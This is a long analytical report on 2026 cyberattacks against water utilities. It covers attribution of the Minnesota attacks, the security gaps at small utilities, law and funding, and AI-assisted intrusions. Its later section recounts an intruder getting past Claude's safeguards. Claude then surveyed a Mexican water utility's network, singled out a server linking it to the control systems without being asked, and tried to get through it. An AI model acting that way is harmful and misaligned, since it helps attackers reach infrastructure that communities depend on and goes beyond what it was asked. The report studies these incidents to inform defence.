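On 30 July, several officials privately told ABC News that investigators were looking at a possible Iranian connection (*Investigators looking into possible Iran connection in Minnesota water system hacks*, 2026). Within a day or so, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that intelligence agencies considered Iran the likely culprit but had not reached a definitive conclusion. The publicly reported reasons were the attackers' methods and the absence of a ransom demand, which had led analysts to a tentative conclusion, according to a Times report quoted by News From The States. Minnesota's IT agency meanwhile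 said it had not yet identified anyone and did not know whether the same culprit was behind every incident.

Neither reason is conclusive. The lack of a ransom demand makes ordinary criminals unlikely, but it fits activists, vandals or another government just as well. The methods only partly resemble those of the spring campaign. Both waves hit internet-exposed PLCs, and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos saw the same preference for small, poorly protected utilities in March and in Minnesota. But the FBI had observed the July tampering only on two product lines from one manufacturer, and neither line is among the models that the 22 July update lists as targets. The July attackers also mostly locked staff out of their devices, which is cruder than quietly rewriting the programs. Gaudette calls the method "very low-hanging fruit", and so many people could use it that it is weak evidence of who the attackers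 were.

Some specialists were more confident. Joe Slowik, a threat researcher at the data company Dataminr, attributed the attacks to the cyber command of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and an unnamed expert told McLaughlin that intelligence supported that attribution. If so, the best evidence is secret and outsiders can't assess it. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior official in the FBI's cyber division, recommended that people "treat it like it's Iran until proven otherwise". That is a sensible rule for a utility planning its defenses, but it isn't evidence of who carried out the attacks.

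Nobody had claimed the attacks by 12 August. This is a little odd, because CyberAv3ngers, the group behind the 2023 campaign, left a slogan at Aliquippa and has boasted of attacks that never took place. Alex Orleans of Sublime Security thinks Iran's cyberattacks are meant to turn Americans against the war and to impress the regime's own leaders. An unclaimed attack could still turn Americans against the war if the press blames Iran anyway, and impressing the regime's leaders doesn't require a public claim.

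Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, suggests that Iran had a more strategic aim, which was to show that it could cut off water to military bases and data centres. The known victims are weak evidence for this. Braham would be an unlikely place to start for an attacker who wanted to threaten a base, and its mayor thought that the attackers were looking for exposed connections rather than targeting his city in particular.

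President Trump said on 31 July, "I don't think there was an Iranian cyberattack," and blamed Minnesota's government for being "grossly incompetent", CyberScoop (2026) reported. He did not say who else might have done it, according to CP24's *Trump says Iran not to blame for Minnesota cyberattack* (2026), and the White House referred questions back to his remarks. Governor Tim Walz replied that Trump "knows exactly who is responsible", GDN Online reports.

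Even if incompetence could explain why an attack succeeded, it would not show who carried it out, and Minnesota's government does not run the water systems of the other states. Specialists told Sherman and Jacobson (2026), in *Trump blames Minnesota for water systems cyber attack*, that it was too soon to dismiss Iran. It was also too soon to be certain that Iran was responsible. The security writer Bruce Schneier, who does not favor the president's theory, called the attribution "preliminary" in Schneier on Security's *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems* (2026).

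The government had still not publicly named a culprit on 27 August, according to eSecurity Planet. It took other steps against Iranian hackers, but these did not identify who carried out the July attacks. According to Greig (2026), *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack*, the Treasury imposed sanctions on 24 August on several men it accused of working for Iran's intelligence ministry, which is separate from the IRGC. On 3 September the State Department offered $10 million for information on Amir Yaryab, who it says leads the IRGC's cyber command and oversees CyberAv3ngers. In the passages that Greig quotes, the department lists energy, shipping, finance and other targets, but mentions neither water nor the July attacks. The government does not appear to have formally attributed those attacks during the autumn.

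### Whether AI drove the attacks

Neither of the two notices the government issued on 30 July mentions AI. The tampering they describe is simple. Attackers reached devices that were open to the internet and changed a few settings, and the owners could no longer log in or see what the equipment was doing. AI might have helped someone do this faster, but it was not necessary for this kind of attack, since intruders with modest skills had taken over dozens of exposed devices in 2023.

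The agencies' silence about AI is some evidence that the attackers didn't use it, because three weeks later some of the same agencies did report AI use in a different set of intrusions. But it is not conclusive. The July notices were short, appeared within days of the first attacks, and were meant to get devices off the internet. The agencies also had little chance of seeing how the attackers had prepared. A device can show that someone changed its settings, but the change looks the same whether the person learned how to make it from a chatbot or from the manual.

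The case for AI involvement rests mostly on that later warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA and other US agencies, 2026), which concerns attackers who use AI to write tools for breaking into Siemens equipment. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, Sabin (2026) connects the warning to the July attacks by writing that the AI-written script targets a device with "a key role in the ongoing attacks" on water systems. That is true only if "device" means PLCs in general, because the FBI had seen the July tampering only on another manufacturer's products.

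There are links between the two. Both involve internet-exposed PLCs, and water is one of six sectors that the August warning lists as most targeted. The strongest link is that the 22 July update includes the same manufacturer among those whose equipment the Iranian-affiliated group had attacked. But this ties the August activity to the spring campaign only loosely, since the August warning names no country, and it ties neither of them to the attack on Braham. The behaviour also differed. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, describes the August activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, whereas the July attackers were already disabling equipment.

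SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* merges events in a similar way. It quotes Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, who describes a "trajectory" in which attackers defaced screens in 2023, rewrote safety programs by July 2026 and were using AI by August. But sophistication did not rise steadily from one campaign to the next. CyberAv3ngers had already replaced the programs on some devices in the 2023 campaign. The rewriting of safety programs was reported in the 22 July update, so it preceded the wave that hit Minnesota, and most of that wave was cruder. The attacks that did the most visible damage in 2026 were among the simplest.

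A more careful argument is that AI saves attackers time. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an industrial security company, told Sabin that attackers once had to obtain a device or study technical manuals before they could target it. A model can shorten that work. This would have mattered most to the group that altered safety programs, because its members had to understand what the programs did. Locking an operator out takes some knowledge of the device but almost none of the plant. The agencies' technical account of the safety-program intrusions describes manufacturers' ordinary engineering software and does not mention AI.

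The number of targets in July also doesn't show whether the attackers used AI. Attackers have long used ordinary software to search the internet for exposed equipment and repeat the same few commands on each device they find. Michael Crean of the security company SonicWall told McLaughlin that his firm had seen a recent spike in such searching, and a similar one in March. The attackers could have searched with tools made by AI or with tools that were years old.

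Dana Simberkoff of the software company AvePoint told SecureWorld that AI helps attackers find exposed equipment and work faster, but that "the vulnerabilities were already there". This is a reasonable general view, but it isn't evidence about the July attacks. Better evidence would have to come from the attackers' side, such as files on a seized computer or an AI company's records of an account's requests. Such records have exposed other attackers who used AI, but investigators do not appear to have published any about the July attacks.

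## What audits and surveys show about small utilities

The attackers of July 2026 seem to have chosen whatever equipment they could reach, so the danger to other towns depends partly on how many have left equipment exposed. The main studies only partly show how many have. Auditors interviewed officials, inspectors visited utilities and researchers scanned networks from outside, but none of them drew a random sample of small systems, which make up four-fifths of all water systems.

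### Audits and inspections

From April 2023 to July 2024, GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the security of water systems. It visited one drinking water system and two wastewater systems, and interviewed regulators, trade associations and utility staff. It deliberately included states where cyber incidents had already affected water systems. GAO calls its sample "nongeneralizable", so the report can't show how many utilities struggle with security, though it can help explain why some do. For instance, regional staff at CISA told GAO that neglect of basic precautions, such as updating software, was a significant problem.

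GAO directed much of its criticism at EPA, which leads federal work on water security but had never assessed cyber risk across the whole sector or written a strategy based on such an assessment. EPA published both in January 2025. Hinchman told Congress in May 2026 that the strategy so far contains only broad, qualitative measures of success, which makes it hard to tell whether utilities are getting safer. GAO had also asked EPA to obtain an independent peer review of the software it offers utilities for assessing their own weaknesses. In February 2026 EPA said it expected to complete that review late in the year, according to Hinchman's team.

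EPA announced in May 2024 that more than 70 per cent of the water systems its inspectors had examined since September 2023 were violating basic parts of the law on risk assessments and emergency plans. Inspectors also found staff sharing a single login and former employees who still had access, the same lapse that let a former employee into the Kansas system.

The 70 per cent figure covers only the systems that EPA inspected, which may not be typical. The law applies only to systems that serve more than 3,300 people, so the figure excludes the smallest utilities. A violation can consist of a missing or inadequate document, so a utility with sound defences could still fail an inspection. Complete paperwork also doesn't rule out a pump that can be reached from the internet.

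### The Inspector General's scan

The broadest of these studies also left out small utilities. The *Management Implication Report* (2024) from the Office of Inspector General, EPA's internal watchdog, describes a scan of 1,062 drinking water systems, each serving at least 50,000 people and together serving more than 193 million. The scan was passive, examining from the outside what each utility showed to the internet without trying to break in. It covered more than 75,000 internet addresses, an average of about 70 per system.

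On 8 October 2024, the scan rated 97 systems, about 9 per cent of the total, as having critical or high-risk weaknesses. These systems served about 26.6 million people. Another 211 systems, serving 82.7 million, had less serious weaknesses.

The ratings came from a score based on each problem's impact, its risk to the organisation and how often it appeared. The scored categories included email security and general IT upkeep as well as software flaws, so a high score did not necessarily involve equipment that controls water. The Inspector General nevertheless warned that attackers who exploited the weaknesses could disrupt service or cause "irreparable physical damage". That may be true of some utilities, but an outside scan can't establish it, because it did not test whether an intruder could get from the public-facing network to the pumps or whether staff could then take over by hand.

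An outside scan can also miss serious weaknesses, so a clean result is only partly reassuring. For example, if a contractor has connected a pumping station through a mobile network, the station's internet address may not be among those that researchers associate with the utility.

Other people who cite the number tend to omit these limits. In *Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale*, Tisdale (2026), a former National Security Council official, told a House subcommittee that most rural systems have a single treatment plant and a single operator, then cited the 97 systems as evidence of the danger. She also described the scan as an EPA survey. The Inspector General did not scan any small utilities, though she may well be right about rural ones.

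Another popular figure, that about 80 per cent of American water systems lack "even basic cyber hygiene", has even weaker support. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) cites a senator's press release for it. Without a known sample or a definition of "basic", the number is of little use for estimating risk.

### Counting exposed equipment

In October 2024 the security company Censys found nearly 400 operator displays, known in the industry as HMIs, at American water facilities that people could reach from the public internet. According to WaterISAC's *Censys Identified Nearly 400 Internet-Exposed HMIs Connected to U.S. Water Facilities*, 40 of them had no login, so anyone with a web browser could have controlled the equipment. Censys gave its findings to EPA, and by May 2025 fewer than 6 per cent of the displays still let outsiders view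 or control them without logging in.

For a small utility, a control display that outsiders can open is much more worrying than a poor email score, because whoever opens it is already viewing the plant's equipment. Its exposure alone doesn't show what an intruder could achieve, since one display might control a town's only well and another a pump with three spares.

Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) puts the number of computers and devices running industrial control software that were exposed to the internet in early 2026 at about 134,000 worldwide, with more than 40,000 in the United States. These totals cover every industry, so they can't be used to calculate the share of water systems that are exposed. WaterISAC warns that such counts tend to be inflated. Industrial equipment is easy to find online, but it is much harder to tell whether a particular device runs anything important.

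EPA (2026) announced that in 2025 it found weaknesses at 277 water systems and eliminated 350 weaknesses. It did not say how many systems it had examined, so this is another count that cannot be converted into a rate. The results do confirm that the problem extends well beyond the towns in the news, and that EPA can persuade some utilities to fix it.

### Why small utilities fall behind

Tisdale told the subcommittee that in most rural systems, a single operator treats the water, checks the meters and takes customers' calls. Some of these operators have a part-time helper, but they have no IT department. They can't realistically be expected to become security experts as well. Even a free tool takes time to install, and its alerts are useless if nobody has time to read them. Some rural utilities also lack the broadband to run modern security tools.

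The shortage will probably get worse. Tisdale reports that 57 per cent of rural water operators plan to retire within ten years, and nearly a third within five.

Old equipment is harder to secure. Many plants were built before anyone expected strangers to reach the controls, and ageing OT is often incompatible with modern security software, according to a task force report that Hinchman cites. Replacing a PLC that still works may look like a waste of money to a board that also has to fix leaking pipes. Utilities must also meet legal limits on contaminants in their water, whereas most security improvements are optional.

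Money for this comes largely from water bills, and small towns have few customers to share a fixed cost. If a security specialist costs $120,000 a year, the salary adds 10 cents to each monthly bill in a city with 100,000 customers and $10 in a town with 1,000. According to Tisdale, security tools cost three to five times as much per person in small communities as in large ones. Willson (2026), in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, points out that small utilities also have price-sensitive ratepayers.

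So towns rely on contractors, who sometimes add the unrecorded mobile connections that CISA warned about in July. Censys found that about 70 per cent of the exposed industrial hosts it observed worldwide were on consumer and mobile networks. The public record for such an address often lists the telephone company instead of the organisation that owns the equipment. A researcher who finds an exposed pump can then warn only the telephone company, which has no authority over the device's settings, and the warning may never reach the town.

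### What American law requires

The Safe Drinking Water Act requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including the security of their computers, and to prepare an emergency plan. They must review their assessments every five years. The Congressional Research Service counts almost 9,600 of these systems. They make up 19 per cent of community water systems but serve almost 93 per cent of the people who use community systems.

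The assessment is voluntary for the other 40,000 or so systems. The population cut-off makes sense for protecting the most people with the fewest inspections, but less sense against attackers who attack any system they can reach. Braham, with about 1,700 residents, was well below the cut-off.

The duty is weak even for utilities above the cut-off. A utility certifies to EPA that it has carried out the assessment, but the law sets no specific security standards. In 2022 the Inspector General found that EPA was not reviewing the quality of the assessments and had not kept accurate contact details for water systems. EPA took at least 100 enforcement actions between 2020 and 2024. Aliquippa and Muleshoe were both large enough for the law to apply, and intruders still got into their equipment.

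EPA tried to go further in March 2023 with a memorandum that told states to examine OT security when they inspect water systems. State inspectors already visit every three years to check treatment equipment and operations, so EPA would not have needed to build a large inspection force of its own. Opponents challenged the memorandum in court. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argued that EPA had bypassed the legal procedure for making rules and stretched the inspections beyond what the Act allows. EPA withdrew the memorandum in October 2023.

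There was also the practical objection that an inspector who can judge a filter may not be able to judge a computer network, and that a poor inspection could give a town false confidence. But many of the weaknesses that intruders have exploited are basic, and a short checklist would have caught some of them.

EPA has since reviewed its own powers in a report completed in January 2025. EPA found that nothing requires small drinking water systems and wastewater systems to assess their cyber risks, and that existing laws limit what it can do about this. It proposed new legislation. EPA still has emergency powers under the Act, and Blumenthal, in *EPA Warns Water Utilities Against Cyberattacks*, thinks it might use them. These powers are better suited to a known danger at one plant than to routine weaknesses at thousands of plants.

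### The European Union

The European Union has a broader law, the NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022. It requires operators in a range of sectors, including drinking water, to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. But it generally covers medium-sized and large organisations, so, like American law, it leaves out many of the smallest waterworks. In 2024 an intruder burst a pipe at the Danish waterworks in Tureby, which served only a few villages.

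Censys data suggest that exposure may be falling in Europe. The region's share of the world's exposed industrial hosts fell from 36.5 per cent in 2024 to 32 per cent in early 2026, while the worldwide total rose by about 4 per cent. These figures imply that the number of exposed hosts in Europe fell from roughly 47,000 to 43,000. Censys mentions NIS2 as one possible reason but cautions that its data can't establish the cause.

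France, Italy and Belgium accounted for about 85 per cent of the decline in Europe's share. If the directive were the main cause, the decline would probably have been more even across the EU's 27 member states, although governments have put it into national law at different speeds. The count also covers all industries, so it is weak evidence about water systems in Europe.

### Taking equipment off the internet

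After the July attacks, federal agencies advised utilities to disconnect their control equipment from the internet where feasible. This is probably the best place to start, because it removes the easiest way in and often costs little. The near-disappearance of open displays after Censys alerted EPA suggests that it can work on a national scale. (Some owners might have fixed theirs anyway, and a display that now asks for a login may still be online.)

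The main objection to removing remote access is distance, which is why most small towns connected the equipment. Many could keep remote access by putting it behind a secured connection, but someone has to set that up and maintain it, and the town may have to hire the same contractor who left the equipment exposed. In a 2025 report, EPA recommended setting security expectations for vendors and consultants, but small towns need to know what to put in the contract for this to help.

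Equipment is harder to fix when nobody can trace its owner. A state or a contractor could list every remote connection at its utilities, but the list would be valuable to an attacker.

### Practising manual operation

Manual operation helps a utility withstand a cyberattack, regardless of who the attacker is or whether they used AI. When ransomware hit the treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, in the spring of 2026, staff ran the plant by hand for several hours and the water remained safe. Arkansas City, Kansas, also switched to manual controls after an incident in September 2024.

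Practising manual operation mostly takes staff time. A town could use Wright's proposed "Day without Automation" to learn where it needs more people or hand controls, but a town with one operator can hardly spare that person for a day. An operator responsible for four towns could not run all four plants by hand at once, and the July attacks hit dozens of systems within two days. Neighbouring utilities could agree to lend each other staff, though an attack on the whole region might leave none to lend. Exercises are still worth holding before the most experienced operators retire.

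### Travelling experts and volunteers

Rural water associations already use "circuit riders", specialists who travel from one small utility to the next. Tisdale wants Congress to fund circuit riders for cybersecurity, and some members have proposed bills to do so. Unlike a guidance document, a circuit rider can find an undocumented connection in the pump house and fix it while the operator watches.

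If each expert visited two utilities a week for 50 weeks a year, about 400 experts could reach all 40,000 of the smallest systems annually. Assuming $150,000 each for salary and travel, they would cost $60 million a year. The Congressional Research Service also warns that anyone with access to many utilities becomes an attractive target. The July attackers may already have benefited from contractors who had set up several customers' networks in the same way.

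DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer security experts that grew out of the DEF CON hacker conference, launched the Water Watch Center with the National Rural Water Association in August 2026. The center pays security companies to monitor and protect utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people, at no charge to the utilities (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*). Monitoring could be valuable in a town with nobody to watch its network. Tisdale says the Chinese group Volt Typhoon went undetected for at least nine months at the water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts.

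By late November the center was helping utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*), and more than 100 systems had contacted it (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). More than 45,000 systems are small enough to qualify, so only about 0.2 per cent had been in touch, though that is a fast start for a new charity. The systems that ask for help may also be the ones that already take security seriously. The center depends on donations, and DEF CON Franklin's founder thinks the federal government will ultimately have to step in.

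The White House is trying a similar programme with Texas, in which private companies look for weaknesses at no cost to utilities. Kramer and his colleagues welcome the intention but argue that such programmes leave the underlying causes in place. Any free service that ends when its funding runs out has the same limitation.

### Federal money

Congress has created several grant programmes for water security, but according to the Congressional Research Service it has never specified funding for two of them, a 2018 programme meant to help community systems of all sizes and a 2021 programme that would support new technology. It has funded a programme for larger systems since 2023. In August 2025, EPA announced that this programme was offering about $9 million to systems serving at least 10,000 people, for protection against extreme weather as well as hackers.

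FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, called the $9 million "only a drop in the bucket". It criticised the absence of cybersecurity requirements and the small number of projects the money would support. The sum was nearly four times the size of New York State's programme, but shared equally among the roughly 4,500 eligible systems, it would have given each about $2,000.

Other federal money is badly suited to small towns. The main fund for water infrastructure mostly lends through the states, for terms of up to 40 years, which make more sense for pipes than for security software. A separate cybersecurity grant programme for state and local governments usually requires towns to cover part of the cost and wait to be reimbursed for the rest. Tisdale, who helped design that programme at the White House, now thinks it excludes rural water utilities, because they have neither the spare cash nor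 the staff to write a competitive application.

Small towns may not be the right place to start, however, because securing a larger system protects about a hundred times as many people. Systems serving 10,000 people or more average about 60,000 customers, while those below the 3,300 cut-off average about 600. Kramer and his co-authors would give large utilities stronger defences and small ones hands-on help. That division seems sensible because large utilities can employ specialists to maintain complex protections, while a small town may need only a safe connection and a working hand switch.

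Tisdale argues that small utilities matter beyond their own customers because more than 400 military installations rely on civilian water systems, many of them rural. This is a good reason to identify the small utilities that serve a base or a hospital and help them early, but not to treat all 40,000 alike.

The administration's 2027 budget request would cut the Department of Homeland Security's spending on infrastructure assessments and related work by about 42 per cent, and the part of CISA that works with other agencies and with utilities by about 65 per cent. Hinchman warned Congress that such cuts could limit the government's ability to help water systems find their weaknesses. States may make up some of the difference. *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks* (Teale, 2026) reported that several lawmakers proposed new state funding after the July attacks.

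### Binding rules

Supporters of binding rules can point out that efforts have been mostly voluntary for more than two decades. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, told Willson that the July attackers exploited the absence of "basic cybersecurity controls we've known about for, honestly, decades". If thousands of utilities still haven't taken a cheap, well-known precaution, another advisory may not change much.

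Opponents of stricter rules say that utilities lack the staff to carry them out. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the committee responsible for water, called the attacks "frightening" but said that utilities need more resources. A town that can't meet the existing requirements probably couldn't meet stricter ones, and a fine would leave it with less money to fix the problem. Requiring every utility to report its weaknesses to EPA or another body also carries a risk, because a hacker who broke into that body could steal all the reports.

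Several water associations support a compromise in which an independent organisation would write the standards and EPA would oversee it, much as in the electricity industry. The Congressional Research Service notes that power networks are connected, so an attack in one state can cause failures in others, while a disruption to water usually stays within one community. That weakens the case for copying the electricity rules. But separate water utilities can use the same equipment and contractors, so one method of attack can still affect many of them at once.

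A narrow rule would avoid much of the disagreement. Congress could forbid utilities from leaving control equipment on the public internet without proper protection, and pay for someone to help the smallest ones comply. Inspectors could check compliance more easily than they could judge the quality of a long risk assessment. The rule would not stop an insider or a skilled intruder who entered through the office network, and it would still depend on finding equipment that the utility doesn't know it has.

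### Bills in Congress

On 10 August 2026, Democratic senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act. It would allow EPA to make utilities fix weaknesses the agency identifies, and would require large utilities to undergo cybersecurity evaluations. It also proposes $600 million a year for water cybersecurity, or about $12,000 per community water system. A spokesperson for Schiff told Willson that the senator might try to attach the bill to a larger one before the end of the year. Republicans and the water industry have long resisted such mandates.

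The Senate's bipartisan Water Resources Development Act, S. 4949, passed committee in July. It would renew the grant programme for larger systems, let small and disadvantaged communities use an existing grant for cybersecurity, and support training and WaterISAC membership. None of the provisions listed by the Congressional Research Service would impose security standards on utilities.

The House passed its own water bill in September (Walton, 2026, *Federal Water Tap, September 21, 2026*). It is narrower than the Senate's, as Willson (2026) noted in *Senate releases bipartisan water projects bill* when the Senate text came out in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Water Resources Development Act of 2026* (2026) mainly covers rivers, harbours and flood control, and none of the 45 sections in its opening title has cybersecurity in its name. The Senate's grants cannot become law unless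 the two chambers agree on a single text, and they do not appear to have done so by early December.

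## Attackers known to have used AI against water and industrial systems

Most of the weaknesses that auditors found would let an intruder in with or without AI. Investigators seldom get evidence from the attacker's side that would show what AI adds. Three published accounts link AI to attacks on water or industrial equipment. They cover an intrusion at a Mexican water utility, a campaign that five American agencies warned about, and malware (malicious software) aimed at Israeli water plants. The Mexican case is by far the best documented, because the intruder left records that researchers could find.

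### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government bodies. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found evidence of the break-ins, including long conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude, while searching online for traces of active hackers. Gambit said the intruder stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Gambit's researchers did not think a foreign government was involved and believed the intruder wanted the identities of as many government employees as possible.

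One of the victims was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit asked the industrial security company Dragos to examine that intrusion, and Dragos reported its findings in *AI in the Breach*. Dragos analyzed more than 350 recovered items, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. The intruder had Claude plan the work, write the tools and run them, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the data that came back and write it up in Spanish.

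The intruder got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that passed information between the office network and the control systems. The intruder had not told Claude to look for industrial equipment and showed no meaningful knowledge of operational technology (OT), but Claude identified the server's purpose, rated it a valuable target and looked for a way through it into the control systems. The attempt failed.

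Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had reached them. The recovered material came from the intruder's side, so it is very good evidence of what the intruder tried to do with the models but weaker evidence of what happened inside the utility. The utility did not immediately comment when reporters asked. Some of the other organisations disputed Gambit's account. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. Sources also differ on the number of victims. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) gives nine government agencies, while the web page for Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* gives eleven organisations as well as the utility.

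Dragos concluded that AI had saved the intruder a good deal of time and could make OT "more visible to adversaries already operating inside IT environments", but that it had added no new industrial capability. Dragos estimated that the intruder wrote tools in hours that would traditionally take days or weeks, and one tool went from a basic version to a polished one within two days. The techniques were already well documented in public. In its investigations, Dragos had not found any attacker whose AI could compromise and disrupt infrastructure on its own.

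The added visibility may matter more than the time saved. This intruder had come for data and, without Claude, might have taken the office files and left. AI may therefore have caused an attempt on a water utility's controls that nobody would otherwise have made. An estimate of uplift would miss this effect if it considered only how much AI improves the chances of attackers who already want to reach those controls.

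It is harder to say how impressive the model's recognition of the server was. An experienced industrial hacker might have known at once what the server did, and a less experienced one could have looked it up. But someone searching for identity records has little reason to look up an unfamiliar server, whereas a model told to survey the whole network will examine it along with everything else.

A faster intrusion leaves the utility less time to notice it. Suppose a utility checks its office network's security alerts once a week. If an intruder needs three days to find the route to the control systems, the chance that a check falls within that time is 43 per cent. If the intruder needs three hours, the chance is about 2 per cent. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) urges its members to put early detection first. WaterISAC thinks AI is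 enabling more people to attack OT, but describes attacks of this kind as "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated".

Some descriptions of the Monterrey case use stronger terms. In an advertisement for its full report, Dragos calls it the "first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment". A failed attempt to get into a control system is arguably an attack on it, but many readers will picture something worse. Ari Ben Am of the think tank FDD told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need" specialised knowledge of industrial systems. The case supports a narrower claim, because someone without that knowledge found the way towards the control systems but didn't get in. It can't show what such a person could do to a plant once inside.

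### What Anthropic and OpenAI said and did

According to Claims Journal, Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. It acknowledged that the user eventually got past Claude's safeguards, though Claude still refused some requests after the campaign began. It also said it uses examples of malicious activity to teach Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its latest models, included probes that can disrupt misuse.

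OpenAI said it had identified attempts to use its models in ways that broke its rules, and that the models had refused. It too banned the accounts. Its statement is hard to reconcile with the investigators' findings. Gambit says the intruder turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or needed more information, and Dragos found that GPT models had processed data from the victims' networks. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI was describing only the requests it had recognised as violations, but then its statement does not show how much its models helped with the rest.

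The bans came late, as Anthropic describes its investigation as a response to Gambit's first findings, which Gambit published on 25 February, about two months after the intrusions began. A ban also has limited effect on someone who can open another account or switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately.

However, AI companies can sometimes catch attackers because they hold records of the attackers' requests. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign in which suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers tried to use Claude against about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. The developer of a commercial model may be able to see an attack on a water utility being prepared, before it reaches the utility's network and the utility has any chance to detect it.

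### The warning of August 2026

On 19 August 2026, the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, announced a joint advisory with CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the EPA (NSA, 2026). The advisory is about tools for breaking into Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs). It covers several industries besides water and is only loosely connected to the July attacks on American utilities.

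In an advisory that mixes observation with inference, NSA, CISA and other US agencies reported that attackers were searching for poorly protected controllers in the United States and using AI to write and refine scripts for breaking into them. The attackers disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies describe this activity as reconnaissance and capability development.

The agencies assessed that the attackers were "likely" preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure. That is a reasonable inference, since few people have an innocent reason to build disguised tools for entering other people's industrial equipment. But the same behaviour would also fit a group that wanted to sell access, or one that wanted the ability to attack but had not decided to use it.

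The agencies report that the attackers both read and changed data stored on controllers. They suggest that the changes may have been meant to explore the devices, test the tools or prepare for later disruption, and they describe disruptive changes as still to come. They do not report that any plant lost control of its equipment or that any customer lost service.

Some accounts of the advisory draw this distinction less carefully. Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* uses "attacking" in its headline, although its text distinguishes the activity from "confirmed destructive attacks". The advisory's own wording contributes to the confusion, since it calls the activity "an active threat" and lists the serious accidents that unauthorised access could cause.

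The agencies did not say how many victims there were, so outsiders cannot tell how many controllers the attackers entered. They also did not name the attackers or the AI model, or explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that several of the agencies referred questions to the NSA and the White House, neither of which had replied when the article appeared.

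The strength of the finding about authorship depends on what evidence the agencies have. An AI company might have given the government an account's records, or the attackers might have left AI conversations behind, as the Monterrey intruder did. Either would be strong evidence. If the agencies judged only from the look of the code, the finding is much weaker, since people and models can write very similar scripts. The agencies may well have good reasons for keeping their evidence secret, but readers have to take the finding on trust.

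Even proof that AI wrote the scripts would not show how much it helped, because many competent programmers now use AI to write code they could have written themselves. The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make such tools, but they give no figures and no comparison with attackers who work without it. The scripts drew on public information about the equipment and exploited known weaknesses, so a skilled attacker could have used the same material without AI, though perhaps more slowly.

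Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems, thinks AI has made it easier for people who could not have written an attack script before to turn a published weakness into a working one. "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time," he told Greig. He also described the activity as the first half of a disruptive operation and said the second half is easy once the first is done. That may be right if the attacker only wants to stop a device, but it is less convincing if the aim is to make a town's water unsafe, because the attacker would still have to understand the plant and get past its buffers.

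The agencies' main advice, such as updating controllers and taking them off the internet, would have been the same without AI. Small utilities already needed to take these steps, and the advisory is mostly another reason to do so.

### ZionSiphon

ZionSiphon is malware that targets Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a copy first surfaced on 29 June 2025, days after a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran. Whatever part AI played in it, the case is weak evidence of what the much stronger models of 2026 can do.

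The security company Darktrace brought the ZionSiphon program to wide attention on 16 April 2026. *Inside ZionSiphon* (Hall, 2026), Darktrace's analysis, found that the program's author meant it to run only in Israel and had listed several of the country's main water facilities. Parts of the program were intended to interfere with chlorine and pressure controls. It also contained political messages, including one supporting "our brothers in Iran, Palestine, and Yemen" and another referring to poisoning the people of Tel Aviv and Haifa.

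If the messages are sincere, this aim is more alarming than any the intruders at Aliquippa or Muleshoe expressed. But messages in a program are easy to write, and these may have been there to frighten people.

Hall judged that the version Darktrace examined did not work as intended. He suggested that it might have been unfinished, released too early, or deliberately disabled by its author for testing. He still saw it as part of a growing trend of experiments with malware for industrial equipment. Hall does not say in his analysis that AI wrote any of the malware.

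Other companies made that claim. Dragos' *ZionSiphon*, by the malware analyst Jimmy Wylie, calls the program "a poor attempt at generating OT malware using an LLM", or large language model, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT. Wylie concluded that it would not cause significant harm at a plant and was not a credible threat to critical infrastructure. He thought turning it into a working weapon would easily take months, and he withheld technical details that might help someone do so.

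Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* similarly describes the program as probably a mock-up or a non-working proof of concept, and says parts of the code resemble what a language model might produce. DomainTools' *ZionSiphon OT Malware First Attempts?* lists AI assistance only as a possibility, but agrees that the program could not work as a weapon against industrial equipment.

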